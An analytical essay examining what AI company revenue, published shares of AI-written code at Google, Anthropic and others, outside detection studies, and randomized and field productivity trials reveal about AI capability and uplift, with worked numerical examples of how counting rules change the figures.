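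We can't yet tell from total revenue whether the growth was a single surge or capability comes in steps, because both explanations allow for a surge early in 2026 and a slower summer. Revenue by type of work would help more. If the growth was a single surge, spending on coding should level off and nothing of similar size should replace it. If capability comes in steps, spending on some other kind of work should take off soon after the release of the first model that can do it.

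Ramp began publishing spending by department in November. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the spending it could classify in October, but they spent less than at their summer peak. Customer support's share rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October. This could be the start of a second surge in spending, though Kharazian says support has not grown nearly as fast as engineering did early in the year. He also considers support work a good candidate for cheaper and faster models. If he is right, firms may just be finding new uses for abilities that models already had.

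Following the same customers over time would also help. For example, spending by firms that first bought a coding agent in December 2025 should rise and then stay level if there was one surge, but climb again after each important release if there are several steps. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes such data.

Weekend use is a clue to whether agents have reached the next threshold, doing long projects without supervision. Agents that did so would work as much on Sundays as on Tuesdays. Kharazian and his colleague Ryan Stevens found that Sunday's share of businesses' weekly token use fell from 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, close to its 6.5% share of ordinary card transactions, as Freedom Bunker reports. The share may have fallen because ordinary offices joined the startup programmers who used to work through the weekend, even if some agents had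 become more independent. Weekend use also wouldn't reveal an agent that works alone for six hours after someone starts it on a Tuesday morning. But unsupervised agents that run all week were evidently not a large part of business use by September.

These early data fit a single surge in coding slightly better than a series of steps, but they cover only a few months. Kharazian notes that engineering teams' use was still rising, so the slowdown in coding may reflect lower prices more than weaker demand.

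### Do jumps in revenue follow model releases?

AI revenue and benchmark scores correlate closely from 2023 to 2026 because both rose over that period. Any two things that grew throughout those years would also correlate closely, such as revenue and Anthropic's headcount. A stricter test is whether revenue growth speeds up after important releases and not at other times.

Anthropic's run rates allow a rough version of this test. The table uses the same assumed dates as the check against its accounts.

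| Period | Run rate | Average growth per day |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-July to December 2025 | $4 billion to $9 billion | 0.5% |
| January to February 12, 2026 | $9 billion to $14 billion | 1.0% |
| February 12 to April 6 | $14 billion to $30 billion | 1.4% |
| April 6 to mid-May | $30 billion to $47 billion | 1.2% |
| Mid-May to July | $47 billion to $65 billion | 0.4% |
| August and September | $65 billion to $71 billion | 0.1% |
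| October | $71 billion to $81 billion | 0.4% |

Revenue growth doubled in the weeks after the release of Opus 4.5 and stayed high until May. This is the strongest evidence for a link between capability and revenue. The delay before the peak makes sense if firms needed time to try the model and roll it out.

October is a weaker case. Anthropic launched Opus 5.5 on September 22, according to Reuters' *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), and growth picked up the next month. thezvi had predicted an impressive fourth quarter because of that model. Yet spending on Anthropic's tokens through Ramp rose only 0.5% in October, while spending on OpenAI's rose 2.1%. Ramp covers mainly US businesses and misses their purchases outside its platform, so the growth may have come from elsewhere. But if the release had made customers everywhere spend more, spending through Ramp should have risen more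 too.

Frequent releases limit how much this test can establish. Anthropic released at least five versions of Opus between November 2025 and September 2026. If a company releases a model every two months, half of all days fall within a month after a release, so a jump in revenue for any reason has an even chance of looking like a response to one. The releases that didn't lift growth are therefore informative. thezvi reports that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, and growth fell over the spring and summer. This suggests that a launch raises revenue only if customers find the model worth paying for, although a model's sales may influence a commentator's view of it.

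Customers adopt new models quickly. Models released in the six months to September 30 accounted for over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, according to a passage from the prospectus quoted in the finance newsletter OnlyCFO. That percentage includes any spending that customers moved from older Claude models to newer ones, so it doesn't measure how much revenue the better models added. It does suggest that Anthropic would have struggled to keep its sales if it had stopped releasing models while its rivals continued.

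### Anthropic's slow third quarter

Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew 47% in the third quarter of 2026, after growing 144% in the second. If thezvi is right that Claude mainly lost ground to rival models, revenue may depend more on how a company's models compare with its rivals' than on how capable they are. Suppose a model completes 70% of a customer's tasks and its best rival completes 60%. A year later the model completes 80%, but the rival completes 85% for the same price, so the customer has a good reason to leave even though the model has improved.

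OpenAI's growth supports this explanation. Its run rate rose 70% in the third quarter. Anthropic's rose 24%, from about $57 billion at the end of June, assuming it grew steadily between its announcements. In the second quarter, Anthropic's run rate roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose by less than a fifth. On Ramp, Anthropic's token revenue fell 13% in September.

The timing fits less well. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, the model that thezvi considers impressive, on September 3, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra* (2026). The rollout could have hurt Anthropic in September, but spending on Ramp had already stalled in August. Another cause on thezvi's list, the data-retention terms of Anthropic's Fable model, is unrelated to rank.

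Rank can't explain the whole slowdown either, because growth in the two companies' combined run rate also fell, from 57% in the second quarter to about 40% in the third. In Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, Kharazian attributes the stall in business spending mainly to falling prices for the leading models, along with cheaper and better models at every level. He rejects the claim that summer caused the stall, because customers' token use kept growing over the same months while their spending did not. That is a good argument against a seasonal drop in use, though use might have grown even faster at another time of year.

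The quarter suggests that one company's revenue is an unreliable measure of how capable its models are. Combined revenue is a better measure.

### A small group of heavy spenders

According to Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the twelve months to September 30, 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. More than 1,900 brought in at least $1 million, and about 250 at least $10 million. The $100,000 group included more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue.

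Many of the firms behind this twelvefold increase were probably existing customers whose spending rose past $100,000, rather than new ones. Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers it had a year ago, including those who cut back or left, now spend about nine times as much in total as they did then.

Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months rose by about 1,200%, or thirteenfold. If the retention figure covers the same revenue and period, revenue from customers who were already there a year earlier would have grown ninefold, which accounts for about two thirds of the increase. New customers would account for the rest.

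Retention is an average in which the biggest spenders count most. For example, a company might have 100 customers who spend $1 each and one who spends $100. If the large customer's spending grows to $1,700 and nobody else's changes, the total rises from $200 to $1,800. Retention is then 900%, although 100 of the 101 customers spend no more than before.

Anthropic's actual revenue is also spread very unevenly across its customers. According to Sacra, customers who spent more than $100,000 contributed 74% of revenue over twelve months, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers contributed the rest, an average of about $230 each. The five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion each on average. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that many customers have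 no long-term contract and could cut their spending at any time.

Such concentrated revenue can still come from many users. Freedom Bunker guesses that the two customers behind nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue were the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which sell access to many programmers. If that is right, one Anthropic customer can represent a very large number of users, and its decision to switch models could look like a collapse in demand.

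### Surveys of firms

Broad surveys show business use of AI growing much more slowly than AI companies' revenue. Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. About 18% did at the end of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a share of 19.8% in early May, and Outlook Business reports about 22% by July. The share of firms using AI grew by about a fifth while the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic more than tripled.

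Older Census figures are not comparable with newer ones because, until November 2025, the bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* criticized that question for producing implausibly low adoption rates.

Ramp's own rate was 56.8% in October, more than twice the Census rate, but both could be right. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp counts its own customers that made any payment for AI during the month, while the Census Bureau surveys a sample meant to represent all US businesses. Ramp's measure leaves out firms that use only free tools and includes firms that pay for subscriptions nobody uses. But its rate is also rising slowly. It rose by one percentage point in October, and a month earlier Kharazian wrote that it felt like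 the "top of the S-curve".

Spending can rise much faster than adoption because the average new customer spends little. On Ramp, 1% of businesses account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. If those businesses double their spending, the total rises by 80% without any new customers. If the number of other customers grows by 10%, and the new ones spend as much as the existing ones do on average, the total rises by 2%. A survey that counts each firm once gives equal weight to the median firm on Ramp, which spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, and the median firm in the top 1%, which spent about $10,200.

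This also makes the number of firms using AI a poor guide to future revenue. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that adoption at US firms had stalled and described demand as "surprisingly flimsy", citing the Census survey, two surveys of workers and Ramp's data. Over the next nine months, revenue grew faster than ever. Few additional firms may have been adopting AI, as the surveys indicated, but the growth came from firms that already used it.

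Revenue is also weak evidence of how much customers benefit from AI. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten said their organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, but only 37% said it had raised operating profit at all, as Benaich notes. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. The share reporting a profit effect had not risen. These are the respondents' own judgments, and a company may need more than a year to earn back what it spends on an agent.

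Yotzov and colleagues ran a larger survey of about 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. According to the summary in Klement on Investing's *High hopes*, 69% of the firms used AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. The executives estimated that AI had raised productivity by about 0.3% over the previous three years and expected it to add 1.4% over the next three.

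## How the share of AI-written code is counted

Accounting rules define revenue, but no comparable standard defines AI-written code. A company that publishes a code share decides which code to include, what unit to count in, and what counts as written by AI. These choices can change the share by tens of percentage points even if the company's engineers work exactly as before.

### Three shares from the same code

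Suppose a team merges 10,000 lines of code in a month. Its engineers typed 2,000 of them and accepted 3,000 from autocomplete, which suggests how to continue the code at the cursor. An agent wrote the other 5,000. The agent also wrote 20,000 lines of scripts that the engineers ran once and never merged.

| Counting rule | Calculation | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-written lines, out of merged lines | 5,000 / 10,000 | 50% |
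| Agent and autocomplete lines, out of merged lines | 8,000 / 10,000 | 80% |
| Agent and autocomplete lines, out of all lines written | 28,000 / 30,000 | 93% |

Each rule measures something useful. The first shows how much merged code comes from agents, and the second shows how little of it people still type. The third is the least stable because it also counts code that nobody keeps. If the agent had written 80,000 lines of throwaway scripts instead of 20,000, the share would be 98%, even though the merged code would be the same.

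Most codebases contain files that ordinary software generates automatically. If a team merges 8,000 lines written by AI and 2,000 typed by people, its AI-written share is 80%. If it also merges 2,000 automatically generated lines and includes them in the total, the share drops to 67% (8,000/12,000), although people typed no more code than before.

The share also depends on whether a team counts lines or commits. Engineers save their work in commits, which are sets of changes that can range from one line to thousands. If the 10,000 merged lines arrived in 100 commits and AI contributed something to 95 of them, the team could report that 95% of its commits involved AI.

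Attributing lines of code to AI or to a person is harder than counting them. Version-control software records which account submitted a line, so an engineer who pastes in code from a chat window appears as its author. If an agent drafts a function and an engineer rewrites half of it, the company needs a rule for dividing the credit. "AI-assisted" is a much broader category than "AI-written" because it also covers code an engineer writes herself, such as a fix for a bug that a model found at her request.

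### What companies have published

Google has published the longest series of these figures. Al-Sibai's *Google CEO Says 25 Percent of Its Code Is Now AI-Generated* reports that Sundar Pichai, the company's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. In *Cloud Next '26*, Pichai (2026) put the share at 75%, up from 50% the previous autumn. Jacobs's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* gives figures for several other companies, and Anthropic has published two of its own.

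| Company and date | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Google, October 2024 | More than 25% | New code generated by AI and accepted by engineers |
| Microsoft, April 2025 | 20–30% | Code written by AI in some projects |
| Google, autumn 2025 | 50% | New code generated by AI |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 70–90% | Code written with Claude Code assistance, across teams |
| Google, April 2026 | 75% | New code generated by AI and approved by engineers |
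| Snap, April 2026 | At least 65% | New code generated by AI |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | More than 80% | Merged lines attributed to Claude |

Ranking the companies by these numbers would be a mistake. Microsoft's figure covers only some projects, and Anthropic's January figure covers assisted code.

Meta's internal targets use yet other units. One was for agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups. Another, for the first half of 2026, was for 65% of engineers on some teams to write more than 75% of their committed code with AI. A team could meet the second target with AI writing only about 49% of its code (0.65 × 0.75) if all its engineers commit equal amounts and the remaining 35% use no AI.

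Units also change when other people repeat a figure. CRN's *Google Q1 2025 Earnings* (2025) reported that the number of Google employees accepting AI-suggested code had exceeded 30%, up from 25% in October. But the October figure was a share of code. In a June 2025 podcast quoted by Amplenote, Pichai again gave a share of code but was vague about what was counted, saying that around 30% of it "now uses AI-generated suggestions or whatever it is".

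### Google's formula

*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) gave a more precise measure. It reported in June 2024 that AI completed 50% of code characters. This share is the number of characters engineers accepted from AI suggestions divided by the total number they accepted or typed, excluding pasted characters.

Tabachnyk, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Productivity Gains with AI-based IDE features*, use a stricter formula:

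Share = accepted AI characters / (accepted AI characters + typed characters + pasted characters)

One formula for the AI share excludes pastes of whole files and pastes of 1,000 characters or more. Over four weeks in March 2025, it gave an AI share of 28.7%. Leaving all pastes out of the denominator gave 70.6% for the same four weeks.

Together, the two results show that of every 100 characters the engineers entered, about 29 came from AI suggestions, 12 from typing and 59 from pasting. Neither way of treating pasted text is clearly right. Much of it is presumably existing code that engineers are moving or reusing, which is hardly new writing. Some may have come from a chatbot, which the formula doesn't count as AI-written.

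Google hasn't said whether Pichai's figures use this formula, but the early ones fit the version that includes pastes. That version's 28.7% for March 2025 falls between his figures from October 2024 and June 2025. His "more than a quarter" came four months after the engineers' figure of 50%, so he was almost certainly using a different rule from theirs.

The later rise to 75% is harder to interpret. If Google kept pastes in the denominator throughout, AI's share roughly tripled in eighteen months. If Google dropped them during that time, the change could account for most of the rise, because the formula without pastes already gave 71% in March 2025. There is no evidence that Google made this change. But the published formula counts suggestions accepted in a code editor, and by April 2026 Google's engineers were handing whole tasks to agents. Google has presumably extended its method to cover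 agents' work, but it hasn't explained how.

### Anthropic's assisted and authored code

Anthropic published its 70–90% range when it launched a tool that lets customers measure their own use of Claude Code. According to *Understand Claude Code’s impact with contribution metrics*, the tool matches records of Claude Code sessions with the code a team submits to the code-hosting website GitHub. It counts code as assisted only when it can link that code to Claude Code with high confidence. The range seems to describe differences between teams, so nobody can calculate a company average from it without knowing the size of each team.

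The figure of more than 80% is better defined. In a footnote, Anthropic describes it as the share of lines merged to production that it can attribute to Claude. Anthropic also explains there that company leaders' public estimates of 90% or more were higher because they included scripts and experimental code. So the gap between the two figures is similar to the gap between 80% and 93% in the worked example.

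Anthropic gives two reasons why its figure is conservative. Its system for attributing lines misses some of Claude's work, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include automatically generated files. If such files made up 10% of merged lines and Claude wrote exactly 80%, people would have written at most the remaining 10%. Claude's share of the code that wasn't automatically generated would then be at least 89% (80/90).

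Even so, it is unclear whether the figure covers research code, the code that matters most for the claim that AI is automating research. The main text refers to code merged into Anthropic's codebase, while the footnote refers to lines merged to production, meaning code that runs in live systems. Teams can keep research code in a shared codebase without ever putting it into production. The footnote also doesn't specify how to count a line that Claude drafted and an engineer changed.

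The share from before Claude Code, in the low single digits, may be less reliable than the latest figure. Engineers then copied Claude's suggestions from a chat window. If the company attributes lines by matching them to session records, as its customer tool does, it would have credited most of that pasted code to the engineers. Some of the rise since then would come from better records. The rise is too large for better records to explain all of it, but they could make it look more sudden than it was.

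### Dario Amodei's 90% prediction

The best-known dispute over a code share began in March 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He didn't specify whose code he meant or how to count it.

Six months later, Amodei said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of the code at Anthropic. About a month after that, he told Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff that his prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether this meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei replied that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Based on the first answer, journalists reported that AI was writing 90% of Anthropic's code.

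Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, disputed this in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*. He estimated that AI wrote around 90% of merged lines on only a minority of teams, and that the average across Anthropic was "more like 50%". He thought the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50% if the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once.

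Greenblatt relied on Amodei's public statements, private discussions with Anthropic employees, and an employee's claim of 90% at a conference, which Greenblatt considers false. Outsiders can't check the private discussions, and he doesn't say how many people he spoke to or whether they had seen measured data. He had also predicted that Amodei's forecast would fail, which gave him a small stake in the result. Amodei's qualification supports Greenblatt's view that the company average was below 90%, but the main evidence for the 50% figure is Greenblatt's own account.

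Anthropic's later figure is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it. A share of about 50% in October 2025 would have had to rise by 30 percentage points in seven months to pass 80% in May 2026. That is fast, but coding agents improved a great deal over those months. Greenblatt expected AI to reach 90% of Anthropic's code 9 to 15 months after the prediction (December 2025 to June 2026). In the fourteenth month, Anthropic still reported only "more than 80%" of merged lines, though the true share may have been higher for the reasons in its footnote.

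Amodei's prediction was probably wrong about merged code at Anthropic, but may have been right if throwaway scripts count. Many people understood it as a prediction about the whole software industry, and in that sense it was clearly wrong. Google's share was 50% that autumn. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted with an average of 42% of the code they contributed in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

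Greenblatt argues that if Anthropic considers the share important, it should publish the figure in a credible document and state exactly what the figure includes and how it was measured. He suggests system cards, the reports that AI companies publish on a new model's abilities and safety tests. He trusts precise claims in Anthropic's system cards because they have more safeguards against false statements than interviews do. He concedes that system cards are a slightly odd place for the figure, though the one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 already included a survey of how staff used the model.

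This proposal is sensible, mainly because system cards appear regularly. A company that reports the same measure with every major model can't easily wait for a month when the figure looks good or change the counting rule unnoticed. Anthropic's 2026 essay gave a definition and some caveats, but it gave only one precise date and no series of figures showing the share over time.

### Detecting AI-written code from outside

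Researchers can't inspect a company's private code, but they can study public repositories, the online folders where programmers store and share their projects. They look for the style of AI-written code or for traces that AI tools leave.

In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognize AI-written functions (small, self-contained blocks of code) in the programming language Python. They needed pairs of functions that did the same thing, one written by a person and one by AI. For the human half, they mostly used functions from 2018, before capable AI coding models existed. For the AI half, one language model described each human function in English, and a second wrote a new function from the description alone.

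They then applied the classifier to 31 million functions from public projects on GitHub. They estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions by US contributors in December 2024, compared with 24.3% in Germany and 11.7% in China. Their estimate for the US in 2020 was 0%, which is reassuring because AI wrote little code then.

The classifier scored 0.964 on a standard measure of accuracy, the area under the ROC curve. If it compares a random AI-written function with a random human-written one, it gives the AI-written one the higher AI score 96.4% of the time. This is not an error rate for the 30% estimate. That depends on how many AI-written functions the classifier catches and how many human-written ones it flags by mistake:

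True share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (catch rate − false alarm rate)

For example, suppose a classifier catches 90% of AI-written functions and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If AI wrote 30% of the functions, the classifier flags 30.5%, and the formula recovers the correct 30%. If newer models write more like people and the catch rate falls to 60%, the classifier flags only 21.5%, and a researcher who still assumes 90% estimates that AI wrote 19%. A classifier therefore needs new training examples as models change. The study's data also end before Claude Code came out, so its 30% figure is now mainly of historical interest.

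Daniotti and colleagues point out that their US estimate closely matches the shares that Google and Microsoft claimed. This match only weakly supports the company figures, because Google's engineers got both 29% and 71% from the same month of data by using two counting rules. An outside estimate of 30% could therefore match the result of only one rule.

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories for traces of AI coding agents. Some agents submit code from their own accounts, some add their name to the commit message, and others leave only a settings file in the project. The researchers combined several methods and found 850,157 commits involving Claude Code up to the autumn of 2025. Searching only for Claude's own account, the kind of signal most adoption studies rely on, would have found 28,154 of them, or 3.3%.

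How popular a tool seems also depends on whether researchers count pull requests or commits. Counting pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging, finds many from OpenAI's coding agent Codex but misses 79% of the projects where commits reveal Claude Code. Counting commits instead misses almost every project that uses Codex.

Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 detections by hand to estimate how often their search patterns produce false positives. They could not measure how many AI-written commits leave no trace, so their totals are lower bounds. In their data, which run to April 2026, agents make more than 320,000 identifiable commits a month. Anthropic notes that GitHub received roughly a billion commits in 2025, or about 83 million a month. The identified commits would be 0.4% of that total, which may include private projects that the researchers couldn't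 see. Such counts can show that agent use is growing, but they are nearly useless for estimating AI's share of all code.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides the most recent estimate, and it covers AI research and development, the field most relevant here. It examined 2,135 public repositories belonging to 224 organizations. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI-written code. This too is a lower bound, and it counts pull requests regardless of how many lines AI wrote in each. It neither confirms nor contradicts Anthropic's figure of more than 80%, which measures lines in one company's private code and relies on internal records that outsiders don't have. No outside study has tested a laboratory's published share on the laboratory's own code.

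### Why the share becomes less informative near 100%

Even a perfectly measured share becomes harder to interpret as it approaches 100%. If AI writes a fraction *s* of the code, there are 1/(1 − *s*) total lines for each line a person writes.

| AI-written share | Total lines per human-written line |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 |
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |
| 99% | 100 |

When the AI-written share of code rises from 80% to 90%, the total number of lines for each human-written line doubles from 5 to 10. It doubles again, to 20, when the share rises from 90% to 95%. On a chart of the share, the second doubling looks half as large as the first.

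Small errors also matter more when the reported share is close to 100%. If a company reports 80% and is off by up to two percentage points in either direction, the ratio of all code to human-written code is between 4.5 and 5.6. With the same error at 95%, the ratio is between 14 and 33. An unattributed batch of Claude's code or a few large generated files could easily cause an error of that size.

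If generated files make up 10% of merged lines and the company never credits them to AI, its AI-written share can't exceed 90%, even after people have stopped writing code. When the share levels off near that limit, a reader might conclude that AI had stopped taking over more of the work. The number of lines people still write each week would be more useful at that point, and a company that can calculate the share could publish that number.

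The broader the definition of AI-written code, the sooner the share nears 100% and stops being useful for tracking progress. In the autumn of 2026, Pichai called Google's 75% figure "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code that the company touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. By that standard, Google's share is already close to 100%. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google launched Argon, its latest AI system, for coding. Engineers submitted 30% more code changes and had to reverse about a third fewer, as Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* reports. Mint cautions that these figures don't establish how much of the improvement came from AI or whether it will last.

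## Why a high share of AI-written code need not mean faster work

If AI writes 90% of a team's code, the team may be working several times as fast as before or hardly any faster. The speedup depends on how much of the job was writing code, how long people spend checking what AI wrote, and whether the added code is worth having.

Suppose an engineer spends 40% of a 40-hour week, or 16 hours, writing code, and AI makes 90% of that writing free. She saves 14.4 hours, so the same work takes her 25.6 hours and goes 40/25.6, or 1.56, times as fast. If AI removes a fraction *f* of the old week, and checking its code adds back a fraction *r*, then:

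Speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + r)

Here *f* is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. If reviewing AI's code takes 4 hours, a tenth of her old week, the speed-up falls to 1/(1 − 0.36 + 0.1), or 1.35x. If reviewing takes 14.4 hours, the gain disappears, though AI still writes 90% of the code. Even if coding and review took no time, the other 24 hours of her job would limit the speed-up to 1.67x, an example of what programmers call Amdahl's law.

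In that example, AI takes over code she would have written anyway. Suppose instead that she keeps writing her usual 1,000 lines a month and has AI write another 9,000 that she would not otherwise have bothered with. The AI-written share is again 90%, and her line count has grown tenfold. If each added line is worth 1% of one of hers, her useful output has grown by 9%. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* gives a similar example, in which a developer uses Claude to write ten pull requests in a day, but nine are minor documentation updates and one is a critical infrastructure change.

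### Old tasks, new tasks and value

People who say that AI has made them twice as productive may mean different things. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, METR (2026) distinguishes three:

- **Uplift on old tasks** is how much faster AI makes the tasks people did before they had it.
- **Uplift on new tasks** is how much longer the tasks they do now would take without AI.
- **Uplift in value** is how much more their work is worth, allowing for the change in what they do.

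In METR's example, an engineer works eight hours a day and takes an hour to write either a document or a pull request. She splits her time evenly and writes four of each. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. She still splits her time evenly, so she now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, her old tasks take 6 hours instead of 8, an uplift of 1.33x. Her new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would have taken 12 without it, an uplift of 1.5x. METR assumes that the value of her work equals the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, so that a balanced mix is worth more than a lopsided one. Value then rises from 4 to about 5.66, an uplift of 1.41x.

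Her gain in value falls between 1.33x and 1.5x. With AI, she could have kept her even mix and produced a third more of everything. She chose a different mix, presumably because it was worth more, so her gain is at least 1.33x. Without AI, she would need 12 hours to write the same four documents and eight pull requests, but six of each would take the same time and be worth more (6 instead of 5.66). She could therefore match the value of her day with AI in about 11.3 hours, so her gain is less than 1.5x.

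The gaps between these measures of uplift widen as AI speeds up one task much more than another. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 1.67x on old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on new tasks.

In *Formal Uplift*, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove that the order holds if people choose the most valuable mix of tasks and if doubling every task doubles total value. Real people may misjudge how much AI helps them, or spend time using it now because they expect that to pay off later. METR accepts that such reasons could sometimes reverse the order.

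The largest gaps come from what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people take on only because AI has made them quick. One of the two researchers began building personal apps with Claude Code once Opus 4.5 could produce a working app from a single request. Work that would have taken him months now took minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him. For tasks like these, uplift on new tasks can be arbitrarily larger than uplift in value.

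The share of code written by AI and the number of lines per engineer both include code for tasks that people would not have taken on without AI.

### METR's randomized trials

METR (2026) published results in February from its second randomized trial of AI coding tools. The first trial ran from February to June 2025, before the models that made coding agents good enough for everyday work. For that trial, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who listed tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed or banned AI for each of the 246 tasks.

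The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the mistaken belief still matters because it shows that experienced people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work.

The second trial began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the 47 new recruits took an estimated 4% less. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits.

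METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

Withholding only a few such tasks can hide a large speed-up. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Two take 20 hours each by hand and 2 hours each with AI, and the other eight take 5 hours each either way. All ten take 80 hours by hand and 44 with AI, a speed-up of 1.82x. If the developer withholds the two long tasks, the trial will show no speed-up.

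METR also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier for developers to decline to take part. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, and struggled to say how long the original task had taken them. One developer completed none of the tasks for which METR had banned AI.

METR thinks the bias is limited, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, but the missing developers probably include the heaviest users of AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the blogger TFD, estimated a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained most was an estimated 25% faster, though the highest of 57 individual estimates is likely to be high partly by chance. If the withheld tasks were like the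 12% group, including them would barely change the result. But AI would probably have sped them up more than that, since developers had a reason to withhold the tasks on which AI would save them the most time.

METR is changing the design of the study. One option is to assign developers fixed tasks, which would stop them from withholding tasks but would miss whatever they gain by choosing different work now that they have AI.

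### A company that set out to double its output

Field studies don't require anyone to give up AI, but they lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months.

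The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then, the company's own labels credited AI with about 90% of them, or about 40 a month. The number credited to people had fallen from about 21 a month to about 4, so roughly 17 of the AI pull requests replaced ones people no longer wrote, and 23 were extra. A 90% share would have meant ten times the old total only if people had kept writing as many as before.

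AI caused only part of the increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change among other developers at the company whose AI use stayed the same in those months. This removes the effects of anything that influenced the whole company at once, such as pressure from the target. In their preferred estimate, AI multiplied a developer's pull requests by 1.46 at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain built up with use. This later gain is less certain, because developers who get more done also accumulate more AI-written code.

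The average effect over all the months after a developer started using AI ranged from 1.14x to 1.42x, depending on the method, and the two lowest estimates were not statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think the methods behind those two estimates understate an effect that grows over time.

A target also gives people a reason to game it, for example by splitting one change into several. There is little sign of that here, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and new features and bug fixes increased faster than pull requests overall. But the researchers can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

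Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. The company's pull requests roughly tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. By the end, people reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers covered 84%. The company therefore kept its pace partly by having people check less of the code.

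So far, this does not seem to have harmed the company's code. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes than before, but that is a weak test of quality because it misses slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

He et al. regard their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, since the company paid for unlimited AI use and had many new projects. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but in older ones it was 12% and not statistically significant. This fits the slowdown in METR's first trial, where developers worked on mature projects.

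The company's spending also shows that the two indicators can grow much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Some of the new spending replaced spending on Cursor, the company's earlier coding tool, but most of Anthropic's additional revenue from these developers clearly did not correspond to additional pull requests.

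### From lines of code to released software

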